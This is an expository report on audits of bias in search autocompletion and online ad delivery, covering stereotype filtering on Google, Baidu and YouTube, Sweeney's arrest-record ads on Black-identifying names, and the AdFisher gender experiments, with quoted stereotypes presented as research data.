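In *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2023) typed "why are [social group] so" into Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo and examined the content and tone of the completions. The groups fell into eight categories: age, gender, nationality, ethnicity, politics, religion, sexual orientation and lifestyle. They later explained that they had arranged the list to match the groups that Google's policy said it protected, so the audit is a fairly direct test of whether Google applies its policy evenly.

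Google and DuckDuckGo heavily filtered suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and ethnicity, but filtered those about age and gender more lightly. Derogatory stereotypes appeared in the lightly filtered categories. On one engine, completions for women included "sensitive" and "controlling", and on another, those for men included "shallow" and "self-absorbed", according to the slides for Leidinger and Rogers (2023), *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?*. Yahoo filtered least, and its completions for Jews included "cheap" and "rich".

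The filtering does not follow how vulnerable a group is. Leidinger told Hendrix and Rand that Google suggested only "friendly" for Americans and, as she remembered it, "tall" and "smart" for Germans. She thought it suggested nothing for Italians or British people. She did not say this filtering was wrong, but found it odd given the many negative suggestions for men and women.

Google's written policy cannot explain the gap, because it names gender and age alongside race and religion. Google has not explained it. The company may have concentrated on the groups whose treatment caused scandals. Rogers (2023), in *Algorithmic probing*, tested a similar idea by rerunning searches that journalists and researchers had reported as offensive. Google had cleaned up most suggestions about religion, ethnicity and sexuality, but not stereotypes about older people or about men's and women's jobs. This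 only partly fits that explanation, because UN Women's campaign had already embarrassed Google over gender in 2013.

The practical difficulty of filtering by word may matter more. "Women" appears in so many ordinary searches that blocking suggestions containing it would make autocomplete much less useful. Filtering for insulting words would not work well either, because "sensitive" is not an insult in most searches. By contrast, Google could remove suggestions for questions about a small religious group and few users would notice.

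Filtering also varies by language. Rogers found that Google filtered English suggestions more than those in southern European and Balkan languages. *Algorithmic power and African indigenous languages* (2022) describes a similar problem in African languages and attributes it to uneven moderation rather than a shortage of online content. It also describes a dilemma, because closer oversight of what a platform shows in a language can bring closer surveillance of the people who use it.

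### Google compared with Baidu

Google's Chinese counterpart, Baidu, publishes no rules for its suggestions. In *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (2024), Liu, Pinoli and colleagues entered the same kind of question into both search engines in November 2023, using English for Google and Chinese for Baidu. They used 146 of Leidinger and Rogers's groups, leaving out those with no direct Chinese equivalent, such as "frat boys".

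Google gave no suggestions for any of the seven groups defined by sexual orientation. It gave suggestions for only 9 of the 30 ethnic and regional groups and about half of the 47 nationalities. Baidu gave suggestions for five of the seven sexual-orientation groups, almost every ethnic group and every nationality.

An empty list of suggestions does not prove that a company has blocked anything. Baidu returned no suggestions for boomers, hipsters or blondes, and Liu and colleagues think this is because Chinese users rarely search for them. They attribute Google's empty lists for homeless people, Black Americans and Asian children to deliberate caution. This is likely, but they could not check how often people typed those questions. Slow responses can also leave a list empty. In a test of several search engines, AlgorithmWatch found few slanderous or false suggestions from Bing, but noted that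 Bing responded so slowly that some suggestions may never have reached the browser. When it counted only the 762 queries that brought up a suggestion, Bing did worse than Google.

Google and Baidu often suggested a different question from the one Liu and colleagues had begun typing. This happened with 389 of 734 suggestions on Google (53 percent) and 685 of 1,659 on Baidu (41 percent). For example, "why are schoolgirls so" might lead to a question about why teenagers are so depressed. On Baidu, every suggestion about sexual orientation changed the question, and a search about bisexual people brought up a question about why "we" can't talk about bisexuality. These changes could come from a filter that steers users elsewhere, or from software that picks the nearest common search when nothing matches exactly.

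Liu and colleagues then used the language model GPT-4 to label the tone of the suggestions that kept to the original question, about 345 from Google and 974 from Baidu. More than half were negative in every category with any such suggestions, except nationality on Google. The negative share was highest for age and gender, which agrees with Leidinger and Rogers. Google's negative completions included "emotional", "materialistic" and "immature" for "females", and "lonely" and "difficult to work with" for millennials.

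The overall share of negative suggestions is hard to interpret because the study had no neutral comparison term like Baker and Potts's "people". The labels can also be misleading. One of Baidu's completions for poor people was "tired", which was labelled negative but could easily come from sympathy. The comparison between categories is more reliable because the wording was the same throughout.

Baidu's suggestions depended heavily on wording. Liu and colleagues asked each question in two Chinese forms, one formal and one conversational. These returned 1,179 and 1,176 suggestions, but only 579, about half of each list, appeared in both. An audit that uses a single phrasing, as most do, could miss many of the suggestions users see.

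### Stereotypes in YouTube's suggestions

YouTube's suggestions draw on creators' videos and titles as well as past searches. Ha and colleagues collected suggestions from July to August 2023, using a private browser window and connections that appeared to come from five American states. They wrote 84 opening phrases for each of four racial groups, such as "can a black man" or "asian people should", and repeated the collection three times. After they removed duplicates and suggestions that were not about people, such as those about the colour white, 241 remained.

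| Group | Openings with no relevant suggestion (of 84) | Distinct suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| White | 48 (57%) | 99 |
| Black | 49 (58%) | 95 |
| Asian | 67 (80%) | 37 |
| Hispanic | 77 (92%) | 10 |

Searches about White and Black people produced similar numbers of suggestions, but the subjects differed. All six suggestions about hygiene, all four about money and all four about inappropriate behaviour concerned Black people. They included "black man cannot own g wagon", about an expensive Mercedes, and "black people can't hear smoke detectors", an internet joke about laziness. Of the 28 suggestions that Ha and colleagues classed as ethnic humour, 17 concerned Asians, and most of those led to one comedian's videos about strict Asian fathers. The categories are too small for the exact shares to mean much, but the suggestions show that stereotypes passed YouTube's filter as jokes and memes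 without slurs.

Some of the videos contradicted the suggestions that led to them. "Black woman can't buy a dress" led to a scene in which a bridal shop treats a Black customer worse than a white one. "Every black man should have a latte" led to a Black comedian joking that police see a man with a coffee as harmless. Users who don't watch the video see only the suggestion. Google similarly said in its 2018 post that an innocent explanation for a suggestion does not make it acceptable to show.

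Ha and colleagues also found "do white lives matter" among the suggestions but nothing comparable for Black Lives Matter, the movement that the slogan "White Lives Matter" was coined to oppose. They suspect that YouTube had removed references to the movement, but they could not confirm this without access to its filters. If they are right, a filter meant to prevent racist suggestions about Black people may have hidden the name of an anti-racist movement and left its opponents' slogan in place.

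### Differences that no single suggestion shows

A filter examines suggestions individually, so it cannot catch a bias that shows only across many of them. For example, "divorce" is a reasonable suggestion after one politician's name. But if the suggestions for women in politics were regularly about marriages and hairstyles while those for men were about policies, the pattern would be sexist, even though Google had no reason to remove any single suggestion.

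Haak and Schaer looked for this pattern in search suggestions about 55 German politicians, 35 of them men. They followed the chains of suggestions up to eight levels deep and used software to sort the results into politics, places and personal matters. They collected the data in February 2022 and presented the study that year, but the paper appeared online in January 2026.

Women's names brought up a larger share of political suggestions than men's, and a smaller share of places. Earlier studies had found fewer political suggestions for women. The new result is weak. A gap this large would occur about once in 22 tries if there were no real difference, and Haak and Schaer tested many combinations of topic and politician. Gender accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation. A politician's job mattered about as much, and the names of serving ministers brought up more about politics and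 less about their private lives.

The findings may conflict because the studies used different methods. The earlier studies repeatedly collected the short list that appears when someone types a name, while Haak and Schaer also counted suggestions that users would reach only after several further searches. Most people probably see only the first list, so the earlier finding is closer to what they encounter. Haak and Schaer also suggest that sorting such short phrases by topic may be unreliable.

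### The cost of blocking

Google admits that its filters also block some useful suggestions, particularly about named people. In its 2020 post, Google argued that this tradeoff is worthwhile because users can still type the whole search themselves. A user who gets no suggestions has to type only a few more words, since Google estimates that autocomplete reduces typing by about 25 percent on average.

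The loss to the groups concerned is harder to judge. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* had already found in 2021 that Google switched off completion for frequently targeted groups, and that none of the three search engines it tested returned stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. Two years later, Liu and colleagues found Google's lists for these groups completely empty, without even neutral or friendly questions. Someone who wonders why gay people are so often the target of abuse gets the same blank list as someone who wants to mock them. These audits mostly used one opening, "why are they so", which invites generalisations. Blocking only openings like that one would remove little of value, but blocking most searches that mention gay people would leave users without help finding health advice, support groups and legal information. None of these studies tested ordinary searches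 about each group, which would settle how much Google blocks.

Researchers also disagree about what a missing suggestion means. Liu and colleagues treat Google's empty lists as an effort to avoid spreading stereotypes. Ha and colleagues treat the shortage of YouTube suggestions about Asian and Hispanic people as harmful under-representation, though they note that people may search for "Latino" or "Mexican" more often than "Hispanic". Researchers cannot confirm either reading without access to the search records. Chatbot developers face the same trade-off between avoiding stereotypes and under-representing groups when they decide which questions about them a model should refuse.

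A more selective filter would have to judge what each suggestion means to the person who reads it. One of the YouTube suggestions was "how often should a black man wash his hair". Ha and colleagues count it among the stereotypes about hygiene, because such questions appeared for no other group, but they acknowledge that Black men may well be typing it to learn how to care for textured hair. If a filter blocked it because some users find it demeaning, others would lose a useful suggestion.

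## Arrest-record ads on Black-sounding names, 2013

Google's removal rules cover its search suggestions, but its results pages also carry ads written by other companies. In 2012 Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology at Harvard, noticed that searches for names common among Black Americans often brought up ads suggesting the person had been arrested. Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, tested 2,184 names and found a statistically significant racial gap in these ads. Her data could not show the cause. Two economists later bought their own Google ads and found a mechanism that may explain part of the gap.

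### The ad on Sweeney's own name

Adam Tanner, a colleague of Sweeney's, typed her name into a search engine to find one of her old papers, and an ad appeared that read "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?" It came from Instant Checkmate, which sells public records. In the United States, these often include a person's address, phone number and criminal history. Sweeney had never been arrested, and when she paid the company's fee, she found that it had no arrest record for anyone with her name. Tanner, who is white, then searched for his own name, and the company's ad offered background information about him without mentioning arrest.

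After hours of trying other names, Tanner guessed that race explained the difference. Sweeney did not believe him and set out to test his guess. Schmidt (2012) reports in *Researchers Present Findings on Online Criminal Record Websites* that the two described their early findings at Harvard that November. Tanner had also travelled to Las Vegas to question Instant Checkmate, but its call centre manager turned him away.

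Sweeney reports that Instant Checkmate's arrest ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for the name searched. This counts against the explanation that Black-sounding names drew more of these ads because police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate, which gives the company more arrest records to sell under their names. Her paper gives nine names as examples. Searches for three women called Latanya all brought up arrest ads, although the company had an arrest record for only one of the names. Searches for three women called Kristen brought up no Instant Checkmate ads, although two of the names had arrest records, and searches for three women called Jill brought up neutral ads, although all three names had arrest records. Sweeney picked these examples by hand, so they show only that the wording did not depend on the records in those cases. A comparison across the whole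 sample would have been stronger evidence.

### Finding names that signal race

Google lets users see why an ad appeared, and for these ads it said the advertiser had requested the exact first and last name in the search. Invented names were therefore unlikely to trigger the ads, so Sweeney needed the full names of real people whose first names also signalled their race.

Sweeney took first names from two earlier studies of birth records. One, part of an experiment with fictitious résumés, covered babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. The other covered more than 16 million births in California between 1961 and 2000. The Massachusetts study ranked names by how much more common they were among babies of one race than the other. Names near the top of the ranking for Black babies are called Black-identifying, and those near the top for white babies are called white-identifying.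 Sweeney combined the lists and added Latanya and Latisha, which gave 63 first names. She later dropped Diamond because searches for it returned too many results that were not people.

To find last names, she searched Google for phrases such as "Ebony PhD" and copied the names of the professionals who came up. She also took names from PeekYou, a website that gathers people's online profiles. The final list had 835 full names with a Black-identifying first name and 1,349 with a white-identifying one.

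Sweeney then checked whether the first names predicted race by looking at the photographs that appeared with them online. She could judge race from 1,428 pictures. A Black person appeared in 490 (88 percent) of the 558 pictures for Black-identifying names, and a white person appeared in 831 (96 percent) of the 870 pictures for white-identifying names. A few names predicted race poorly; only about half of the pictures for Jamal and Leroy showed Black men. Overall, the check confirms that ads on Black-identifying names would mostly affect Black people.

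### What the searches returned

Between 24 September and 23 October 2012, Sweeney searched for each name once on Google.com and once on Reuters.com, a news site that carried ads supplied by Google. She cleared the browser's stored data before each search so that earlier searches would not influence the ads. She collected 5,337 ads, most of them on Reuters.com, and 78 percent offered public records about the person named in the search.

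Instant Checkmate placed more ads than any other company. On Reuters.com it used 18 ad texts. Its three largest competitors also sold criminal histories, but none of them used the word "arrest" in their ads there. Instant Checkmate's most common text was the neutral "Located:" followed by the person's name (382 showings). Its most common arrest texts were the name followed by "Truth" and "Arrests and Much More" (195 showings), and the name followed by "Arrested?" (176 showings).

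| | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Full names searched | 835 | 1,349 |
| Instant Checkmate ads on Reuters.com | 488 | 638 |
| Of these, ads mentioning arrest | 291 (60%) | 308 (48%) |
| Instant Checkmate ads on Google.com | 366 | 66 |
| Of these, ads suggesting arrest | 335 (92%) | 53 (80%) |

Sweeney's best-known finding is that a Black-identifying name was 25 percent more likely than a white-identifying name to draw an arrest ad on Reuters.com. That figure comes from dividing 60 percent by 48 percent, and the unrounded counts give 24 percent. The absolute gap is between 11 and 12 percentage points.

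Sweeney used a chi-square test to check whether chance could have produced the gap. The test compares the observed counts with those expected if race made no difference. Of the 1,126 Instant Checkmate ads on Reuters.com, 599 (53.2 percent) mentioned arrest. At that rate, about 260 of the 488 ads on Black-identifying names would have mentioned arrest, but 291 did, 31 more than expected. White-identifying names had 31 fewer arrest ads than expected. The chi-square statistic is the squared difference divided by the expected count, added up over the four groups (arrest and neutral ads for each race), and it came to 14.32. If race made no difference, a value that high would occur less than once in 1,000 tries.

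The chi-square test treats every ad as independent evidence, but ads for the same first name tended to be alike. On Reuters.com, the share of ads mentioning arrest was 86 percent for DeShawn, 84 percent for Darnell and 81 percent for Jermaine, compared with 23 percent for Jill and 25 percent for Emma. But Dustin, a white-identifying name, drew arrest ads 81 percent of the time on Reuters.com and every time on Google.com, while three quarters of the ads for Imani, a Black-identifying name, were neutral. With only 62 first names and this much variation among them, the result is less certain than the chi-square figure implies.

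The gap was also wider for the names of professionals than for the names from PeekYou. Among the professionals, 63 percent of the ads on Black-identifying names mentioned arrest, compared with 47 percent for white-identifying names. Among the PeekYou names, the figures were 57 and 51 percent, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in seven. The professionals are also the people an employer or client is most likely to look up.

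Ads also vary in how strongly they suggest an arrest. Sweeney counted any mention of the word, so "Arrested?" after a person's name was treated the same as a text that listed arrest records between background checks and phone numbers. Elsewhere, her paper gives a total of 544 arrest ads instead of 599. The difference of 55 is the number of times the second text appeared, so she seems to have been unsure whether to count it.

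The 25 percent figure compares the wording of ads that appeared, not how often Instant Checkmate's ads appeared. Reuters.com showed 35 arrest ads per 100 Black-identifying names searched and 23 per 100 white-identifying names, a ratio of about 1.5. On Google.com the figures were 40 and 4, a tenfold gap that arose mostly because the company's ads rarely appeared for white-identifying names. Sweeney's paper concentrates on the wording, but whether an ad appears and which text it carries can have different causes.

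### Applying the four-fifths rule

Sweeney also compared her results with the four-fifths rule, the 80 percent threshold that US regulators use to spot disparate impact in hiring. The rule compares each group's "selection rate" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), the share who get the good outcome.

The good outcome here is a neutral ad. On Reuters.com, 40 percent of the ads on Black-identifying names and 52 percent of those on white-identifying names were neutral, a ratio of 77 percent. On Google.com the shares were 8 and 20 percent, a ratio of 40 percent. Both ratios are below the 80 percent threshold, and they stay below it when calculated from the unrounded counts, which give 78 and 43 percent.

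Comparing the rates of arrest ads instead would change the result, giving ratios of exactly 80 percent on Reuters.com (48 divided by 60) and 87 percent on Google.com (80 divided by 92). The rule is based on the good outcome, here a neutral ad, so Sweeney applied it correctly. But the Google.com ratio depends on very few ads, since only 31 ads on Black-identifying names and 13 on white-identifying names were neutral. When almost everyone gets the bad outcome, a few cases can change the ratio a lot.

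Sweeney offered the ratios only for reference, since the rule covers employment decisions and not advertisements. The federal law against job discrimination would help only people who had an arrest record and could prove that an employer had used the ad or the company's information, so it would not help someone like Sweeney, whose name the ad linked to an arrest that never happened. An advertiser could also argue that the US Constitution protects the ads as commercial speech. Courts deciding whether such speech can be restricted first ask if it is misleading, and Sweeney asks whether an ad that hints at a non-existent record would count as misleading.

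Sweeney cited 2012 guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which an employer that rejected applicants solely because of an arrest record risked a discrimination charge. The commission voted to rescind that guidance in October 2026 (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has also sent the White House a proposal to drop decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring. These appear to be the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

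### Four possible causes

An advertiser gave Google the names it wanted to match, one or more texts for the ad, and the amount it would pay for a click. Google then held an auction to decide which advertisers' ads to show. If an advertiser had supplied several texts, Google also chose among them. The racial gap could have arisen at any of these steps.

Instant Checkmate may have supplied more arrest texts for Black-identifying names. Its founders denied this in a conference call with Sweeney on 21 December 2012, saying that they gave Google the same text for groups of last names and did not sort by first name. Even if this was true, the ads could have varied by race unintentionally if different groups of last names received different texts, because last names also differ by race. In the 2010 census, 53 percent of people named Jackson were Black, compared with 11 percent of those named Miller.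 One way to check would be to break down the results by last name.

The company may have bid on more Black-identifying names, or bid more money for them. This could explain the gap in how often its ads appeared on Google.com, but not why the wording differed among the ads on Reuters.com.

Google began by giving every ad text an equal chance, then showed the texts that drew more clicks more often. Suppose that for one name 2 percent of viewers clicked on "Arrested?" and 1 percent clicked on "Located". Google would come to show mostly the arrest text. If people were more likely to click on the arrest text when it appeared with a Black-identifying name, the system would reproduce their prejudice without any data on race. But not every such click would come from prejudice. Sweeney clicked on the ad about herself because it shocked her, and Hiemstra thinks some people click on offensive search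 suggestions for a similar reason.

Google keeps copies of ads in fast storage so that pages load quickly, and Sweeney wondered whether this favoured ad texts that Google had already loaded. Storage alone would not explain a difference between races, but it could make an existing one larger.

Google and Instant Checkmate both replied to MIT Technology Review's *Racism is Poisoning Online Ad Delivery, Says Harvard Professor* (2013). Google said that its advertising service "does not conduct any racial profiling" and that advertisers decide which keywords trigger their ads. It did not mention its own part in choosing which ad text to show. Instant Checkmate said that it had never engaged in racial profiling and had no technology to connect a name with a race. Both companies' statements could be true and the gap could still exist, because an ad system can learn from clicks without either company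 knowing anyone's race.

Sweeney's data could not settle the matter because she saw only the resulting ads, not the company's bids, its list of names, the texts it supplied for each name or the number of clicks. She did learn that Google was choosing among several texts for the same name. Her list happened to include 62 full names twice. On Reuters.com, 37 of them brought up different ads the second time, 7 the same ad and 18 none. That fits a system still trying out texts, but also a company that had supplied harsher texts for some names than for others.

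Before announcing her results, Sweeney recorded many more searches for the same names across 30 websites, because online ads are easy to change. The ads had disappeared from Reuters.com by 25 March 2013 but still appeared on other sites that carried Google's ads, including the Chicago Tribune's.

### A test from the advertiser's side

In 2019, Anja Lambrecht of London Business School and Catherine Tucker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied the problem as advertisers, which gave them access to Google's reports on clicks, bids and the rating of each ad. For their 2024 paper, *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, they combined Sweeney's first names with 14 common last names, removed three names that belonged to well-known people, and ran a separate campaign for each of the remaining 865. Every campaign used the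 same neutral ad about federal government jobs and the same maximum bid of $10 a click.

After six weeks, Google still considered 22 percent of the campaigns on Black-identifying names eligible to appear, compared with 11 percent of those on white-identifying names. All the campaigns had the same wording and bid, so neither could explain the difference.

Lambrecht and Tucker trace the difference to how quickly Google learned that the ads were unpopular. Google gives each ad a quality score, which depends partly on how often it expects people to click. Few people searching for a person want to read about government jobs, so every campaign that received a score got a low one, and Google tended to stop showing it. But Google must show an ad a number of times before giving it a score, and people search for individual Black-identifying names less often, so the ads on those names kept running longer.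 Google estimated an average of about 4,600 searches a month for the Black-identifying names and 13,000 for the white-identifying ones. By the end, 95 percent of the campaigns on white-identifying names had a score, against 74 percent of those on Black-identifying names.

The comparison between equally common names supports this account. When Lambrecht and Tucker controlled for the number of searches, the gap fell from 11 percentage points to about 5, which could be due to chance. Among names with the same estimated 550 searches a month, the gap was about 3 points. Rival advertisers' prices explained some, but less than half, of the gap.

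A second test showed that Google may rate an ad as low quality on little evidence. Lambrecht and Tucker ran ads about employment discrimination on searches that paired the word "discrimination" with a religious group. After one day, Google had rated the ads for Jewish and Muslim searches as low quality, based on 18 and 20 showings. The ads for most of the other groups had appeared at most twice and remained eligible. These ads offered useful information, so the people who searched most often were the first to stop seeing it.

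Lambrecht and Tucker argue that a bad ad poses a greater risk to each person in a smaller group, even if Google rejects it after the same number of showings for every group and the total harm looks equal. If Google needs 100 showings, the ad will reach about 3 percent of a group of 3,000 but a third of a group of 300. Their own campaigns had more mixed results. Over the six weeks, an ad on a white-identifying name appeared 88 times on average before Google withdrew it, against 13 times for a Black-identifying name.

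This explanation best fits Sweeney's Google.com results, because Instant Checkmate's ads could have stopped appearing for the more common names while still running for the rarer ones. It fits Reuters.com much less well. The company's ads took the top position in about half of the searches there that showed any ads, and Google does not give that position to ads it is about to reject. The main gap on that site was also in which ad text appeared, while each of Lambrecht and Tucker's campaigns had only one text. Slow learning might still have played a part if Google settled on the most popular text sooner for common names, but their experiment did not test this.

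Lambrecht and Tucker's study also does not rule out the possibility that Google's system learned from users' clicks. Averaged across campaigns, click rates were almost identical, at 0.53 percent for Black-identifying names and 0.56 percent for white-identifying ones. Pooling all the showings gives 1.1 and 0.7 percent, but Lambrecht and Tucker prefer the average because Google manages each campaign separately. Both measures come from an ad about government jobs, and people may respond differently to a hint that someone has been arrested. Lambrecht and Tucker accept that deliberate choices by advertisers may also have contributed to Sweeney's results.

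Their data suggest the pattern lasted. Among names with enough searches for Google to report on rival advertisers, an average of 2.5 public-record companies competed on Black-identifying names and 2.0 on white-identifying names. Each company also won a larger share of the possible showings, 18 percent for Black-identifying names against 10 percent for white-identifying names. These figures cover only how often the companies' ads appeared, because Google's reports on competitors did not include the ads' wording.

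### A bias score for ads

In the version of her paper published in May 2013, Sweeney suggested that Google measure bias as it runs its auctions and lower the ranking of ads that show it. This remedy would work whatever the cause of the bias. She told Reuell (2013), in *Seeking fairness in ads*, that Google already weighted ads by how well they performed, so this would add one more factor.

In Sweeney's proposed method, software would first sort searches into groups, for example by using birth records to tell which first names are Black- or white-identifying. It would then pick out ads that could cause harm that law or social norms forbid, such as ads for public records, and label their wording as positive, negative or neutral. Finally, it would compare how often each group received the negative wording, using a chi-square test or the four-fifths rule. If the ratio used in the four-fifths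 rule fell below 80 percent, Google would hold back some of the arrest ads on Black-identifying names until the ratio returned to that level.

The method would not affect ads that simply reach different customers. "We're not trying to get rid of all discrimination," Sweeney said, since nobody wants to show fishing rod ads to mothers of newborns. The method would also let an advertiser put "Arrested?" beside every name in the country, as long as it did so equally, so it would address the racial gap but not the insult of the ad itself.

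Lambrecht and Tucker's results suggest that a bias score for a single rare name would settle as slowly as a quality score, so Google would have to pool many names to measure the bias quickly. Sweeney's design allows this because it compares whole groups. But a group average can hide the results for a name like Dustin, whose owners would go on seeing arrest ads even if the group passed the test.

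## Executive-job ads shown to simulated men and women, 2015

The cause of Sweeney's arrest ads remains in dispute, partly because names differ in more than the race they suggest. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) avoided this problem by simulating users who were identical except for one setting. Half were set to male in Google's ad settings and half to female, and all of them then visited job sites. Google showed ads for a coaching service promoting "$200k+" executive jobs 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women. The experiment is strong evidence that the gender setting caused the gap, but it does not show whether Google, the advertiser or rival advertisers were responsible. A repeat two months later was inconclusive.

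### A thousand identical browsers

Google's Ad Settings page showed users some of what the company had inferred about them and let them change it, including their gender. To test how the page affected ads, the researchers wrote AdFisher, a program that simulates a new user by opening a copy of the Firefox browser with no history or stored data.

In May 2014 AdFisher ran 1,000 of these browsers in 100 batches of ten, because the researchers' equipment could handle only ten at a time. In each batch it randomly assigned five browsers to set their gender to female and five to male. Every browser then visited the 100 employment sites that the web-traffic service Alexa ranked most popular. Each one then went to the Times of India's website, reloaded the page several times and recorded the text ads Google supplied. The run took 45 hours and collected 43,393 ads.

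The browsers ran on the same machine, so Google could not have treated them differently because of their location or equipment. Small differences remained, such as which browser in a batch loaded a page first. Random assignment makes these differences equally likely to favour either group, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the gender setting.

This conclusion covers only the effect of the gender setting. Real men and women also visit different sites and click on different ads, which could widen or narrow the gap they experience.

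### The permutation test

Datta and colleagues used a permutation test, which, unlike Sweeney's chi-square test, does not assume that the ads are independent of one another. The ads are probably not independent, because many of them are paid for from the same advertiser's budget.

In a hypothetical test, eight browsers run together, four set to male and four to female. An ad appears 6, 5, 4 and 2 times in the male browsers and 3, 1, 0 and 0 times in the female ones, for totals of 17 and 4. If the gender setting had no effect, each browser would have shown the ad just as often under the other label. Of the 70 ways to assign the male label to four of the eight browsers, only two give a male total of 17 or more: the actual assignment, and the one that swaps the browser with 2 showings for the browser with 3. Chance alone would therefore produce a male total this high about 3 percent of the time,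 which is below the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

AdFisher applied the same reasoning without anyone choosing which ads to count. It used the ads shown to 900 browsers to train a classifier, a model that predicts a browser's gender setting from the ads it received. When tested on the other 100 browsers, the classifier got 93 percent right, compared with about half expected from guessing.

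To estimate how often a score this high would occur by chance, AdFisher shuffled the male and female labels of those 100 browsers a million times. It swapped labels only within a batch, because the available ads change from hour to hour. The probability was at most 0.0000053, the upper limit the method gives when none of the million shuffles matches the real score. The test browsers had played no part in the training, which matters because each group saw more than 500 different ads, and some of those would have favoured one group by luck.

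### Which ads differed

The classifier's weights identified the ads that best separated the two groups. Some of them were:

| Ad | Female browsers that saw it (of 500) | Male browsers that saw it (of 500) | Showings to female browsers | Showings to male browsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "$200k+ Jobs - Execs Only" | 60 | 402 | 311 | 1,816 |
| "Find Next $200k+ Job" | 2 | 11 | 7 | 36 |
| "Become a Youth Counselor" | 0 | 45 | 0 | 310 |
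| "Goodwill - Hiring" | 45 | 15 | 121 | 39 |
| "Jobs (Hiring Now)" | 6 | 3 | 45 | 8 |

The first two ads came from the Barrett Group, a career coaching company. Its main ad reached 80 percent of the male browsers and 12 percent of the female ones. The gap was in how many browsers received the ad, since those that did received it about equally often, 4.5 times on average for the male browsers and 5.2 for the female ones.

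The other ads do not show a consistent pattern of Google offering men the better jobs. An ad about becoming a youth counsellor, which is not an executive job, went only to male browsers. The finding of discrimination rests mainly on one advertiser, which sold coaching and was not advertising vacancies. Datta and colleagues nevertheless argued that encouraging more men than women to seek such coaching could widen the pay gap.

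### Failed repeats

The May experiment was one of five on gender, and the only one to reach significance.

| Date and site | Visited job sites? | Classifier accuracy | Probability of doing as well by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, Times of India | Yes | 93% | 0.0000053 |
| May, Times of India | No | 48% | 0.77 |
| July, Times of India | Yes | 55% | 0.20 |
| July, Times of India | Yes, plus ten popular sites | 56% | 0.14 |
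| July, The Guardian | Yes | 57% | 0.12 |

Running five tests gives chance five opportunities, so the researchers adjusted the May figure for this, and it stayed far below the threshold.

The July run, which repeated the May design, was inconclusive mainly because the coaching ads had almost disappeared, falling from 2,170 showings to 48. All 48 went to 15 browsers set to male. If the setting had no effect, the chance of all 15 being in the male group would be less than 1 in 30,000. The classifier test did not detect this pattern because it scored predictions for 100 browsers, nearly all of which had never seen the ad. Since the same ad had already stood out in May, the July counts support the original finding, but they give no sign that the gap extended to other advertisers.

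The method still worked in July. When half of the browsers visited sites about substance abuse, AdFisher detected a difference between the two groups' ads in every run, mostly because the browsers that had visited those sites received ads for a rehabilitation centre. Their Ad Settings pages did not change, so the page may not list everything that affects the ads. This also limits what a user can learn from it about gender. The controls did have some effect, since browsers that removed an interest in dating received fewer dating ads. This is consistent with the page's gender setting also affecting the choice of ads.

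The experiment later became harder to repeat. The project's website, Carnegie Mellon University's *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising*, explains that Google stopped letting people view or edit their demographic details without signing in, so researchers could no longer set a gender in a fresh browser with no account.

For *Automated discrimination*, journalists at AlgorithmWatch bought ads for six kinds of job in five European countries, with no targeting except location. On Google, the share of women seeing an ad never varied by more than 20 percentage points between jobs, and there was no consistent pattern. In Germany, the ad Google showed most to women was for truck drivers. The test does not contradict the 2014 result, because it covered other jobs and used no advertiser preferences that might stand in for gender.

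### Who caused the gap

*Discrimination in Online Advertising* (2018), by Datta, Datta and colleagues working with legal scholars, sets out the ways the gap could have arisen. Google could have programmed it, the advertiser could have asked for it, rival advertisers could have caused it through their bids, or Google's software could have learned it from users' clicks. Several of these could also have contributed at once.

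The Barrett Group's president told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that he was not sure why the ads went mostly to men. He said the company generally looked for people over 45 with executive experience who earned more than $100,000 a year. The company probably did not exclude women entirely, since 60 of the simulated women received the ad, but it could have bid more for men or run several campaigns.

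The company's stated preferences could also have produced the gap, even if they did not include gender. The simulated users had no age, income or career and browsed identically, so Google could not have inferred different incomes from their behavior. But it could have learned from real users that men are more likely to be highly paid executives, and applied that pattern to browsers that differed only in gender.

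The researchers also showed that advertisers could have targeted men directly. Posing as advertisers in late 2017, they found that Google let them aim job and housing ads at one gender. In another test, they chose interests that correlate with gender, and 75 percent of the more than 23,000 showings of a housing ad went to men. By 2021, Google had prohibited advertisers from targeting or excluding men or women in ads for jobs, housing or financial products, according to *Google Has Been Allowing Advertisers to Exclude Nonbinary People* (2021) by The Markup, a news site that investigates technology. Advertisers could still exclude people of "unknown gender" until The Markup alerted Google.

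Google suggested a different explanation to the Post-Gazette, that women might have seen a greater variety of ads because advertisers generally target women more. The May data give little support for greater variety, since the female browsers saw 545 different ads and the male ones 533. A few rival advertisers paying high prices could still have crowded out the coaching ads. Lambrecht and Tucker later examined this explanation with an ad for science careers.

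The remaining possible explanation is that Google predicted women were less likely to click on the ads. AdFisher never clicked on an ad, so any such prediction must have come from other people's behaviour, perhaps because few women held executive jobs and so few clicked on ads for them.

Only Google and the advertiser had the records needed to choose among these explanations. Google did not officially respond to the researchers. In MIT Technology Review's *Probing the Dark Side of Google's Ad-Targeting System* (2015), a Google spokeswoman said that advertisers can choose their audience and that the company has policies on interest-based ads. The article also reported that Google was studying the researchers' method. Roxana Geambasu, a Columbia University computer scientist who had built a similar tool, cautioned in the article that such examples could be rare exceptions.

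### Who would be liable

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits job ads that indicate a preference for one sex. Regulators eventually interpreted it as a ban on separate "help wanted" newspaper columns for men and women. In 2018 Datta and colleagues argued that software that steers an ad towards men can do similar harm. Women could read the men's column, but they have no way of finding an ad that a platform never shows them.

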